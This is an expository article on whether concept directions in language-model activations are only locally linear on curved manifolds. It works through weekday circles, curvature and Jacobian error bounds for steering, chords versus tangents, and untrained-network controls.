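# Local linearity of concepts on curved activation manifolds

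## Concept directions, curved manifolds and tangents

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers represent concepts. Most start by assuming that a concept such as sentiment, grammatical gender or truthfulness has a fixed direction in the space of those numbers, so that a step in that direction means more of the concept wherever the step begins. A more cautious view is that the numbers lie on curved surfaces and a concept direction is a tangent to such a surface, accurate near the examples used to find it and less accurate further away. The difference matters to anyone who uses a direction to monitor a model or change its behaviour, because both can involve applying the direction far from those examples.

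### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for large models. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text, and perceptron layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

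An activation h is the vector at one layer and one token position, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. Its projection onto a direction w of length one is the dot product w·h, which measures how far h lies along w. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, where the right input puts the activation far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once. These directions need not match any of the d coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show why with a thought experiment about word vectors. Multiplying the vectors by an invertible matrix, and applying the inverse matrix to the weights that come next, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but changes what every coordinate means. They consider the residual stream a space of the same kind,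 so researchers have to search for the directions that represent concepts.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

One way to find a concept direction is to fit a linear probe. Researchers collect activations h from inputs whose label they know, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. The probe's accuracy can depend on how they define the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe how Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black or white" got 62–75% of the stones right. Probes for "mine or yours", which label stones relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers, so the activations did encode the board linearly.

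The other common method needs no fitting. Average the activations on examples with the concept, average them on examples without it, and subtract:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The difference-of-means vector for a concept is the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean activation on examples without it. For truthfulness, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* suggests using several true statements and several similar false ones. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) also divide the vector by its length, so that only its direction remains.

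Linear steering then adds the vector to an activation while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv at some layer, and the later layers use the new activation. The number α is the steering coefficient. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses this formulation.

A steering vector can be computed by averaging the difference vectors from pairs of contrasting examples, which may point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the steering vector as an approximation to an ideal transformation that would turn activations without a behaviour into activations with it. The approximation is probably good if the individual differences point in roughly the same direction as their mean, but if they scatter, a single vector is a poor summary of what the concept does to an activation.

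### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors obeyed a rough arithmetic, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". This suggests that a single offset from male to female works for many words. The pattern had limits from early on. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

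*Toy Models of Superposition* gave the idea its present form. A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that a model responds to. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction Wᵢ and the activation is a weighted sum,

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where xᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give the example of "Paris" as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". Only the step from features to activation is linear here. The features themselves can be intricate functions of the text.

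Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if it lies along a direction, whereas other formats would take several layers to decode. A model can also represent more than d features in a d-dimensional space. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Using these for extra features, which they call superposition, causes some interference between features.

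The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" (LRH) then spread quickly. Lee and colleagues count five papers that used it up to the end of 2022 and 447 in 2025 alone. The scope of the hypothesis often stayed vague. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. A single solid exception refutes the strong form. The weak form is compatible with any number of exceptions, so it is unclear what it rules out. (Mackey and colleagues use "weak" differently, for the claim that activations are sums of straight pieces and curved ones.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

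### The days of the week on a circle

The best-known candidate for an exception is the calendar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a ring. An idealised version makes a good picture for everything that follows. Let the activation for a day be

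h(θ) = c + r (cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂)

Here c is the centre, r is the radius, and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Monday is at θ = 0, and each later day adds a seventh of a turn, about 51°.

A manifold is a set that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A concept manifold is the curve that activations trace as one concept varies, such as the circle of weekdays. The activation manifold is the much larger set of all activations that ordinary inputs produce. The term "manifold" is a little loose here, because Mackey and colleagues point out that under the LRH this set would consist of flat pieces meeting at sharp edges, something like a honeycomb.

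At each point of a k-dimensional manifold, the tangent space holds the k directions that run along it, and the normal space holds the d − k directions perpendicular to those. On the circle the tangent space is a single line, with direction

t(θ) = −sin θ · u₁ + cos θ · u₂

The normal space at a day contains the radial direction, from the centre of the circle through that day, and every direction perpendicular to the plane of the circle. A push in a normal direction takes the activation off the manifold, to a point that no ordinary input reaches. The radius of curvature measures how sharply a manifold bends at a point, and is the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. It is r everywhere on the weekday circle and infinite on a straight line. On a curved manifold, the distance along the manifold also differs from the straight-line distance. Monday to Thursday is 2.69r along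 the arc, which is the geodesic, or shortest path that stays on the manifold, and 1.95r straight through the interior.

If the tangent at Monday is used as the direction for "later in the week", its cosine similarity with the tangent is 0.62 at Tuesday, −0.22 at Wednesday and −0.90 at Thursday (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). At Thursday, Monday's "later" therefore points mostly towards "earlier". Averaging the seven differences between each day's activation and the next day's gives exactly zero, because the steps around a closed loop cancel. "One day later" therefore has a direction at every day of the week but no difference-of-means vector. Neither problem arises on a flat manifold. The tangent space there is the same everywhere, as *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, points out.

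Whether the circle counts against the LRH depends partly on what "linear" means. The circle lies in a flat plane, and Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are "linear" in that sense. They call them non-linear because one dimension is not enough to represent them. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they are linear in the mathematical sense, so they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah cares more about the second, and a circle can satisfy it if each day has its own ray from the origin, with a stronger "Monday" farther along its ray and changes of meaning represented by changes of angle. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) states a multidimensional LRH of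 this general kind, in which each feature has a subspace instead of a line. "Monday" can therefore have a fixed direction, even though the direction of the change from one day to the next varies around the circle.

The seven days of the week give only seven points, which don't establish a continuous curve. Olah suggests checking whether the activation for "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence of a continuous representation.

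### The local formulation

Write h(s) for the activation as a function of the concept's value s. The local view says that the concept direction at s₀ is the derivative v = dh/ds, taken at s₀, so that

h(s₀ + ε) ≈ h(s₀) + εv

for small ε. How small ε must be depends on the radius of curvature. People who say that concepts are "locally linear" can mean rather different things by it, and four claims are worth keeping apart:

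- **Pointwise linearity:** a linear approximation exists at each activation, for small enough steps. Any smooth curve satisfies this.
- **Finite-range linearity:** the approximation stays accurate over steps as large as those people take in practice.
- **Shared direction:** one direction serves for the concept across many contexts.
- **Global linearity:** one direction serves at every activation and every strength.

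The weekday circle has little more than pointwise linearity, because moving by one day turns the tangent by 51°. Global linearity concerns one concept across all activations, whereas Smith's strong form concerns all concepts. Truthfulness could therefore be globally linear in a model that represents weekdays on a circle.

Mackey and colleagues derive a geometric test from this. A concept that follows the LRH occupies a ray from the origin, and moving along a ray only rescales the vector, so the vector lies in its own tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, the vector to each point is perpendicular to the tangent there, so its projection onto the tangent is zero. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the straight components and remove much of the curved ones. They call this a heuristic because vectors on other curved shapes can have a nonzero component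 in the tangent space, and because the result depends on the choice of origin.

The test needs an estimate of the tangent space, and they try two. The first takes an activation's nearest neighbours in a large stored collection and finds the directions in which they vary most. This captures how real activations vary, but covering a high-dimensional space requires an enormous collection. The second uses derivatives to carry small changes in the input tokens forward to the layer in question. It needs only the prompt and the model's weights, but actual text may not be able to produce those changes.

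### A curved manifold or a curved downstream map

The discussion so far covers where activations lie, but not what the model does with them. The layers up to a chosen point turn text into activations, which determines the manifold. The later layers compute a function F, called the downstream map, that turns an activation into an output. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they stress that a probe gives evidence only about the first.

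The downstream map has its own linear approximation. Its Jacobian J(h) is the matrix of first derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ, and for a small change δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + J(h)δ

If F is flat, J is the same at every activation and the formula is exact for steps of any size. If F is curved, J varies with the activation.

The activation manifold can be curved while the downstream map is flat, or the reverse. For example, suppose the weekdays lie on a circle of radius r centred at the origin, and the downstream map reads off a "Monday score", F(h) = u₁·h, where u₁ is the unit vector pointing towards Monday. This map is flat, so adding αu₁ raises the score by exactly α for any α. Moving from Monday along the tangent keeps the score at r, but Tuesday's real activation has a score of 0.62r. The scores differ only because the manifold is curved.

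In the reverse case, the concept runs along a straight line, h(s) = c + sv, and the output is a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The tangent is v everywhere, so steering along v never leaves the line, but the slope of p falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to under 0.02 at s = 4. Extending the slope at s = 0 out to s = 4 predicts a probability of 1.5, when the true value is 0.98. The bend also depends on the quantity measured, since the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal s and so plot as a straight line. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures how the negative log-probability of a target token curves along the steering vector, so its evidence is about the downstream map.

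In a real model both may be curved, and a steering experiment that fails at large α does not by itself show which one caused the failure.

### Ways of testing the picture

Some researchers project activations onto a few dimensions and look for curves, which examines only the manifold. Others compute Jacobians and average them over many inputs to get one linear summary of the downstream map. Some methods divide activation space into regions and fit a separate direction in each. In a steering sweep, researchers raise the steering strength α step by step to find where the output stops changing in proportion to it. Curved steering, as in *Curveball Steering* and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moves an activation along a fitted curve instead of along a straight line. Rotation steering turns the activation towards a concept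 direction and keeps its length, a natural choice because transformers rescale activations before each layer. Transfer tests take a direction fitted on one kind of input and try it on another. *MetaSteer* (2026) sorts steering methods by the shape they assume for the concept, where they intervene and how they compute the change.

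## How far a straight step stays accurate

A straight step along a concept direction can move the activation off the curve where natural activations lie, and it can change the output by a different amount than the Jacobian predicts. For small steps, both errors grow roughly with the square of the step size, so halving the step cuts each to about a quarter. Both are larger when the curve and the downstream map bend more sharply.

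The numerical examples from here on use a weekday circle with a radius of 10 and its centre at the origin. Monday is at (10, 0), and neighbouring days are 51.4° apart. The tangent at Monday is (0, 1). Real weekdays are spaced a little less evenly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days in the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

### Leaving the curve

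Let s be the distance travelled along a curve, so that the tangent v has length one. Near a starting point s₀,

h(s₀ + α) = h(s₀) + αv + (α²/2R)n + terms of order α³

where R is the radius of curvature and n is the unit vector pointing towards the inside of the bend. The α² term comes from the turning of the tangent. After a distance s the tangent has turned by about s/R radians, and adding up that sideways drift from 0 to α gives α²/(2R). A tangent step keeps h(s₀) + αv and drops everything else, so it leaves the curve by about α²/(2R).

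On a circle, Pythagoras gives the exact figure. The step ends √(R² + α²) from the centre, which is √(R² + α²) − R outside the circle. A step of 1 from Monday ends 0.05 outside. The arc from Monday to Tuesday is 8.98 long, and a tangent step of that length ends 3.44 outside. (The formula α²/(2R) gives 4.03, so it is already a bit rough at this range.)

The long step also turns the point too little. A tangent step turns it by arctan(α/R), which is 41.9° for a step of 8.98, but Tuesday is at 51.4°. A step of 12.5 would reach Tuesday's angle but leave the point 6.0 outside the circle. No tangent step can reach Wednesday's angle of 102.9°, because arctan(α/R) stays below 90° however large α is. Normalization, which rescales activations to a standard length, could correct the outward error here but not the error in angle.

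A similar rule holds for surfaces of any dimension. *Fitting a manifold to data in the presence of large noise* (2023) states it using Herbert Federer's concept of reach. The reach τ is the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. For p and q on the manifold, q is at most |q − p|²/(2τ) from the tangent space at p. For a circle, the reach is R and the bound is exact. Tuesday is 8.68 from Monday in a straight line and 8.68²/20 = 3.77 from Monday's tangent. On other shapes, the reach can be much smaller than any radius of curvature because it also shrinks when two distant parts of the manifold pass close to each other, so a gently curved surface that folds back on itself is harder to approximate than its curvature suggests.

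The departure from the curve, as a fraction of the step, is about α/(2R), so it depends on the ratio α/R. On the weekday circle it is 5% for a step of 1 and 38% for a step of 8.98 (using the exact distance). A step of up to about √(2Rδ) stays within δ of the curve. For δ = 0.5 on this circle, that is 3.2, or about a third of a day.

Raval and colleagues varied curvature and steering strength in synthetic data, without a language model. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, mapped them into 512 dimensions, and compared straight steering with their curved method for κ and steering strengths up to 20. The curved method stayed closer to the data, and its advantage grew with curvature. Above κ = 10, it deviated about a third as much as straight steering. This result is consistent with the formula, but it concerns only the manifold.

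How much a departure matters also depends on how widely natural activations scatter. Gupta and colleagues found that in web text, activations for the same day scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding text shifts all seven days together. When they removed this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. For a ring of radius 10, these figures correspond to 6.5 and 2.3. A departure of 0.05 is negligible compared with either, while 3.44 is large compared with the scatter in a fixed context but well within the variation between contexts.

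### The error in the output

The second error has nothing to do with where natural activations lie. Write g(t) = F(h + tv) for the output after a step of size t. Its slope at the start is Jv, and Taylor's theorem gives the rest exactly:

F(h + αv) = F(h) + αJv + ∫₀^α (α − t) g″(t) dt

Suppose the second derivative of F is at most M in size everywhere on the segment from h to h + αv. Then g″ is at most M‖v‖², and since the integral of (α − t) from 0 to α is α²/2, the remainder is at most

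½ M α² ‖v‖²

The length of v appears because researchers often steer with a difference-of-means vector that they have not scaled to length one. Doubling the length of v has the same effect as doubling α, so readers need both the steering coefficient and the length of the vector to work out the size of the step.

The bound applies only if M holds along the whole segment. A map that is nearly linear around h may bend sharply a short distance away, which can't be detected from the Jacobian at h. In networks with piecewise linear activation functions, the map can be exactly linear within a region of activation space and change slope abruptly at the region's edge. When it does, no finite M exists for a step that crosses that edge.

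Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, rely on the same approximation and describe its α² remainder as "empirically negligible" for small α. But their experiment doesn't really measure the remainder. It compares a steering vector with a slightly altered one at strengths up to 3 and finds that classifiers score the resulting texts about the same. The two vectors could have matching effects even if neither effect were proportional to α.

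M also depends on the output. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* uses the negative log-probability of a target token as its loss and splits the second derivative of that loss into two terms. One comes from the curvature of the layers that produce the token scores. The other comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of those scores, and it remains even if the layers are perfectly linear.

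### Why the errors can add or cancel

Three outputs are worth comparing: the one the Jacobian predicts, the one the model gives after the tangent step, and the one it gives for the natural activation at the same distance along the curve. The gap between the prediction and the natural output is, up to terms of order α³,

½α² (D²F[v,v] + Jn/R)

The term D²F[v,v] is the second derivative of F along v and measures how the downstream map bends in that direction. The term Jn/R measures how sharply the curve bends, weighted by how strongly the output responds to a push towards the inside of the bend. If the output does not respond to that push, leaving the curve does not affect it at this order.

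Two toy outputs on the weekday circle are x² + y² and x² − y², where (x, y) is the position in the plane. At Monday, both equal 100 and have zero slope along the tangent, so the Jacobian gives a prediction of 100 for each after a step of any length along the tangent.

- For x² + y², a tangent step of 1 gives 101, but the natural activation one unit along the circle gives 100. The two bends contribute +2 and −2, and the prediction is right for natural activations because they cancel.
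- For x² − y², the tangent step gives 99 and the natural activation gives 98.0. Both bends contribute −2, so the errors add. Over a full day the tangent step gives 19.4 and the real Tuesday gives −22.3, against the same prediction of 100.

A good linear fit to a model's natural outputs doesn't guarantee that steering will follow the same line, because natural outputs determine only the sum of the two terms. Mackey and colleagues prove that two smooth maps can agree everywhere on a manifold and still have different derivatives in normal directions, and therefore different values of Jn. Two models could then behave identically on ordinary text but respond differently to the same tangent step.

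### Tangents and chords

Much of what researchers call linear steering follows a chord of the curve rather than a tangent. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* writes this path as (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, a straight line between two average activations. The chord meets the curve at both ends and passes inside it in between. Its error is largest near the middle, at about c²/(8R) for a short chord of length c, where R is the curve's radius of curvature. A tangent step of the same length starts on the curve and drifts outward, ending about four times that distance away.

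Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives the general version: between nearby points, a straight line departs from the geodesic by an amount of the order of the squared distance. On the weekday circle, the chords from Monday look like this:

| Days apart | Arc length | Chord length | Arc ÷ chord | Midpoint's distance from centre | Angle between chord and Monday's tangent |
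|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.98 | 8.68 | 1.03 | 9.0 | 25.7° |
| 2 | 17.95 | 15.64 | 1.15 | 6.2 | 51.4° |
| 3 | 26.93 | 19.50 | 1.38 | 2.2 | 77.1° |

The chord to Tuesday stays within 1.0 of the circle. The chord to Thursday points almost straight inward, and its midpoint is only 2.2 from the centre, where the idealised model has no natural activations. *Constructing Intrinsic Delaunay Triangulations of Submanifolds* (2013) shows that, for manifolds in general, the sine of the angle in the last column is at most the chord's length divided by twice the reach. The circle again meets the bound exactly.

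The inside of a real ring is mostly empty, but uncertain prompts can produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and the activations moved inward as the prompt became less certain. At an even split between two days, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than for a definite day. They moved along the line from the centre to one of the two named days, whereas the midpoint of the Monday–Thursday chord lies in a different direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

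The ratio of arc length to chord length is a rough indicator of when a straight step becomes inaccurate. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses it to decide when steering between personas, the characters a model can adopt, should follow a curve. Where the ratio is low, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide.

Moving along a chord can produce the wrong distribution of predictions, as Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. The model learned to predict numbers with the same distribution, and its activations for means between 300 and 700 lay along a curve. To steer the model to a mean of 500, they took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. When the steered predictions reached a mean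 of 500, they were spread much too widely. The plotted curve is evidence about the manifold, but the excess spread also depends on how the rest of the model processes points off the manifold.

### What a difference of means estimates

A difference-of-means vector runs from the average of one group to the average of the other, so what it estimates depends on where the two groups lie. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) calls the line through both averages the "difference-of-means line". This line stays on the manifold when the manifold is flat, but when it is curved, even the averages are usually off it.

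If two groups of activations are each tightly bunched and lie close together, the vector from one to the other approximates the tangent at the point midway between them. Subtracting Sunday's activation from Tuesday's gives exactly the direction of the tangent at Monday, while subtracting Monday's from Tuesday's gives a direction 25.7° away from that tangent. Steering usually starts from one of the groups, where the estimated tangent is least accurate.

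Another effect is that when a group covers a stretch of the curve, its average lies off the curve. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) explains this by averaging arrows of length 1 drawn from the centre of a circle. The length of the average arrow, called the mean resultant length, is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. On a circle of radius R, the group's average lies at R times this length from the centre.

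Subtracting the average of Monday to Friday from the average of Saturday and Sunday gives a "weekend" direction. The weekend average has a mean resultant length of 0.90, so it lies 9.0 from the centre. The weekday average has a mean resultant length of 0.36, so it lies 3.6 from the centre, on the opposite side. The vector between them is therefore 12.6 long and runs along a diameter.

At Friday, this vector points forwards in the week, within 13° of the tangent. Adding it to Friday's activation gives a point within 8° of Saturday's direction but 7.8 outside the circle. At Wednesday, the same vector points straight at the centre, and adding it moves the activation to a point 2.6 past the centre, far short of Saturday and Sunday. A vector that correctly describes the difference between the group averages can therefore be nearly tangent to the circle at some inputs and perpendicular to it at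 others.

When both groups are spread round the whole circle, the vector between their averages is short. With Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday in one group and the other three days in the second, its length is 3.2 on a circle 20 across. If both groups contain every day equally often, their averages coincide at the centre of the circle, and the vector contains only sampling noise and any differences outside the circle's plane. Scaling the vector to length one, as Raval and colleagues do, hides how short it was, so the original length is worth recording.

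### What the mathematics leaves open

The formulas show how the errors grow, but not how large R and M are in a real model. In principle, three activations are enough to estimate R. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) uses the radius of the circle through three points, which is the product of the triangle's sides divided by four times its area. For Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, this gives the correct value of 10. The estimate is sensitive to noise when the points are close together. For three points spaced one unit apart on this circle, the middle one is only 0.05 from the line joining the others, so an error of 0.05 in its position can double the estimated curvature or reduce it to zero. Using points further apart reduces this sensitivity, but the estimate then assumes that the curve between them is close to a circle.

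Mabrok measured flatness in six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In small neighbourhoods of activations, a share of the variance on the order of 10⁻⁵ lay outside the tangent plane. Mabrok takes this to show that the manifold is locally close to its tangent plane. But the weekday circle would give the same figure over an arc 0.24 long, which is less than 3% of the distance between neighbouring days. The result therefore doesn't rule out severe errors over a steering step.

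Raval and colleagues studied longer distances in the activations of real models and found that geodesics were substantially longer than straight lines. They estimated these distances with an ensemble of autoencoders, networks that compress activations and reconstruct them. Their method is designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree, so a high ratio of geodesic to straight-line length can reflect sparse data as well as curvature, and it can't be converted into a value of R.

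Gupta and colleagues tested the downstream map by changing activations at an early layer and measuring the response at a late one. Along the ring, the response per unit step was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. In the first two models, the Jacobian at Monday therefore poorly predicts the response only half a day further along the ring. GPT-2 XL's map is much closer to linear along the same kind of ring, so M has to be measured separately for each model, even for a single concept.

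## Whether local linearity makes the hypothesis trivially true

The formulas for tangents and Jacobians hold for any smooth curve and any smooth map. "Concepts are locally linear" might therefore be true of every network, in which case it would tell researchers nothing about what a language model has learned. The argument for this has three steps:

1. If a function is differentiable at a point, it has a linear approximation there. That is what "differentiable" means.
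2. A transformer combines matrix multiplications, softmax, normalization and activation functions. All of these are differentiable, apart from kinks in some activation functions, so the downstream map has a Jacobian at almost every activation.
3. Neither step depends on the weights. A transformer with random weights also has Jacobians, although it has learned no concepts.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a closely related argument about the architecture. Every neural network is linear in the sense people often mean when they call the residual stream linear, which is that a late activation is the sum of what all the earlier layers added. Even without residual connections, one can write an activation as such a sum, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others. The sum also guarantees nothing about steering, because adding a vector at one layer nonlinearly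 changes what all the later layers add.

A comment on *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable* makes the point more bluntly. The forum post suggests that deep networks contain an implicitly linear model. The commenter liked the idea but replied that "it's only locally linear, and the nonlinearity is a lot of what's interesting".

The objection is correct about pointwise linearity of the downstream map. It has much less force against the stronger claims, which observations could refute:

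| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Pointwise linearity | The concept has different tangents on the two sides of an activation |
| Finite-range linearity | The error exceeds a stated tolerance within a stated step size |
| Shared direction | The direction differs between contexts by more than noise can explain |
| Global linearity | The direction gives the wrong change at even one activation or strength |

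Global linearity implies the other three. Neither finite-range linearity nor a shared direction implies the other, so the four can only be roughly ordered by strength. For example, a probability that is a logistic function of w·h has a gradient along w at every activation, so it has a shared direction, but it is roughly linear only over a short range. Conversely, a concept could be linear over a long range in each of two contexts, but along perpendicular directions.

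### Corners and gaps

Even pointwise linearity can fail for a concept. The theorem about differentiable functions applies to the network's maps, but a concept may not trace a smooth curve.

Suppose a model has one feature for positive sentiment and another for negative sentiment, in perpendicular directions W₊ and W₋, and at most one is active at a time. As the text goes from negative to positive, the activation moves in along W₋ to a neutral point and then out along W₊. The tangent is −W₋ before the neutral point and W₊ after it. The path has a 90° corner at the neutral point, so it has no tangent there. Subtracting the activation for strongly negative text from the activation for strongly positive text gives W₊ − W₋, which is 45° from the correct direction on either side.

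Each of these features satisfies the LRH perfectly. The hypothesis predicts corners, since under it the activation manifold is a set of flat pieces meeting at sharp edges. Mackey and colleagues encountered these edges in a small network with a 16-dimensional residual stream, which they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. When they estimated tangent spaces from each activation's nearest neighbours, the estimates were noisy because some neighbours came from a different flat piece. Estimates from derivatives carried forward from the inputs were nearly perfect.

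Kinks in the downstream map seem to matter less. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations in a straight line between prompts with different meanings. In the language model Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates (internal switches in the perceptron layers) changed sign along the line, but the output typically made only one sharp jump. A linear approximation can therefore remain good across many small kinks but become bad across one large bend.

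Discrete concepts raise a different problem, because a derivative is a limit over smaller and smaller steps and there may be no values between Monday and Tuesday. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through the activations for the seven days, and they can have almost any tangent at Monday. The data determine only the chords, which are the straight lines from one day's activation to another's. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a concept direction as the direction of such a chord, using examples that differ only in the concept's value. For a count, the direction from three to four may differ from the direction from four to five, and there is no smaller step to settle which is "the" direction at four.

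A yes-or-no concept such as truthfulness has only one chord, so it makes little sense to ask whether the concept is pointwise linear. The downstream map is still defined everywhere along that chord and its derivative there is meaningful, but the derivative describes how the later layers respond to activations that perhaps no text produces.

The forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* suggests that discrete data may behave continuously when viewed coarsely enough. It also warns that "local" means little unless features occupy low-dimensional spaces. On a high-dimensional manifold, any realistic number of randomly scattered samples will be far apart, so an activation has no close neighbours from which to estimate a tangent.

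### A range needs a yardstick

The claim that concepts are linear over a finite range avoids the triviality objection only if its defenders specify the range in advance. Otherwise they can respond to every failure by saying that the step was too large.

The same map can count as linear or not depending on the scale used to judge it. On the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the tangent at s = 0 predicts p = 0.625 at s = 0.5, and the true value is 0.622. The map is therefore linear for practical purposes if ordinary inputs have values of s between −0.5 and 0.5, but not if they range from −4 to 4. Reasonable scales include the natural spread of activations, the distance between neighbouring values of the concept, and the size of the steering steps people use in practice.

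Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, applied this kind of test to image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They note that researchers usually choose the step size that performs best and assume, mostly without testing, that it is small enough. They changed the pixels by increasing amounts and compared the movement of the vector with the Jacobian's prediction. Their "departure scale" is the first step size at which the movement differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance, in either size or direction.

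In seven trained encoders, the median departure scale for random changes was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels at a tolerance of 10%. One gray level is the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Even at a tolerance of 50%, the median was below one gray level in six of the seven encoders. The linear approximation broke down at even smaller changes along the direction each encoder was most sensitive to. ODIN, a published method for detecting unfamiliar images, takes steps longer than the departure scale in the direction of those steps.

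These encoders all have Jacobians, so pointwise linearity holds at almost every image, but finite-range linearity fails at step sizes researchers use. The numbers describe the map from pixels to vectors, and we can't carry them over to steering in language models.

### Comparing with an untrained network

Passing a finite-range test still doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, Janiak and colleagues moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value toward the other's and measured how far the output moved from its starting point. With random weights, this distance grew almost in proportion to the change in activation over the whole range. In trained models, the output barely changed near either end and jumped in between, and the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training.

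This is the opposite of what one might expect from the objection. The untrained networks were closer to linear over a finite range than the trained ones, so a long linear range in a trained model could be left over from its random start. The measurement only partly tests linearity, because the output's distance from its starting point can grow steadily while the output changes direction. The steps also ran between unrelated prompts rather than along a concept. For pairs of similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the response of a trained Qwen2-0.5B was also close to linear.

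Training had the opposite effect in a much smaller network. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports how far the input to a handwritten-digit classifier could move before the cosine similarity between the true output and its linear approximation fell to 0.95. This distance was 0.2–0.4 in every direction before training. After training, it was about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and about 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. In the untrained image networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the departure scale shrank in inverse proportion to the number of layers, but after training it hardly depended on depth. Random weights seem to have no consistent effect on the linear range, so each experiment needs its own untrained control.

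The same is true of directions found by other methods. In *SAEBench* (2025), linear probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy for a trained language model and 84% for a randomly initialised one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related result for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of candidate feature directions. Automatic scores for how well verbal descriptions fit those features were similar for trained and random transformers.

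### One direction or one per input

A Jacobian gives a direction at each activation, but these directions need not agree. If researchers have to recompute the direction for every input, they need n directions of d numbers each for n inputs, instead of one shared direction. Arcadia Science, a biology research company that uses locally linear networks to study genetics, describes the result as "a large collection of linear models for each input of interest" and says this turns a very hard mathematical problem into a challenging data problem.

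Computing a new direction for each prompt can still be useful for steering a model, where it may not matter whether the direction resembles the last one. But these directions are a weak explanation of how the model represents a concept, because we can't use them to predict anything about the next prompt without computing another Jacobian.

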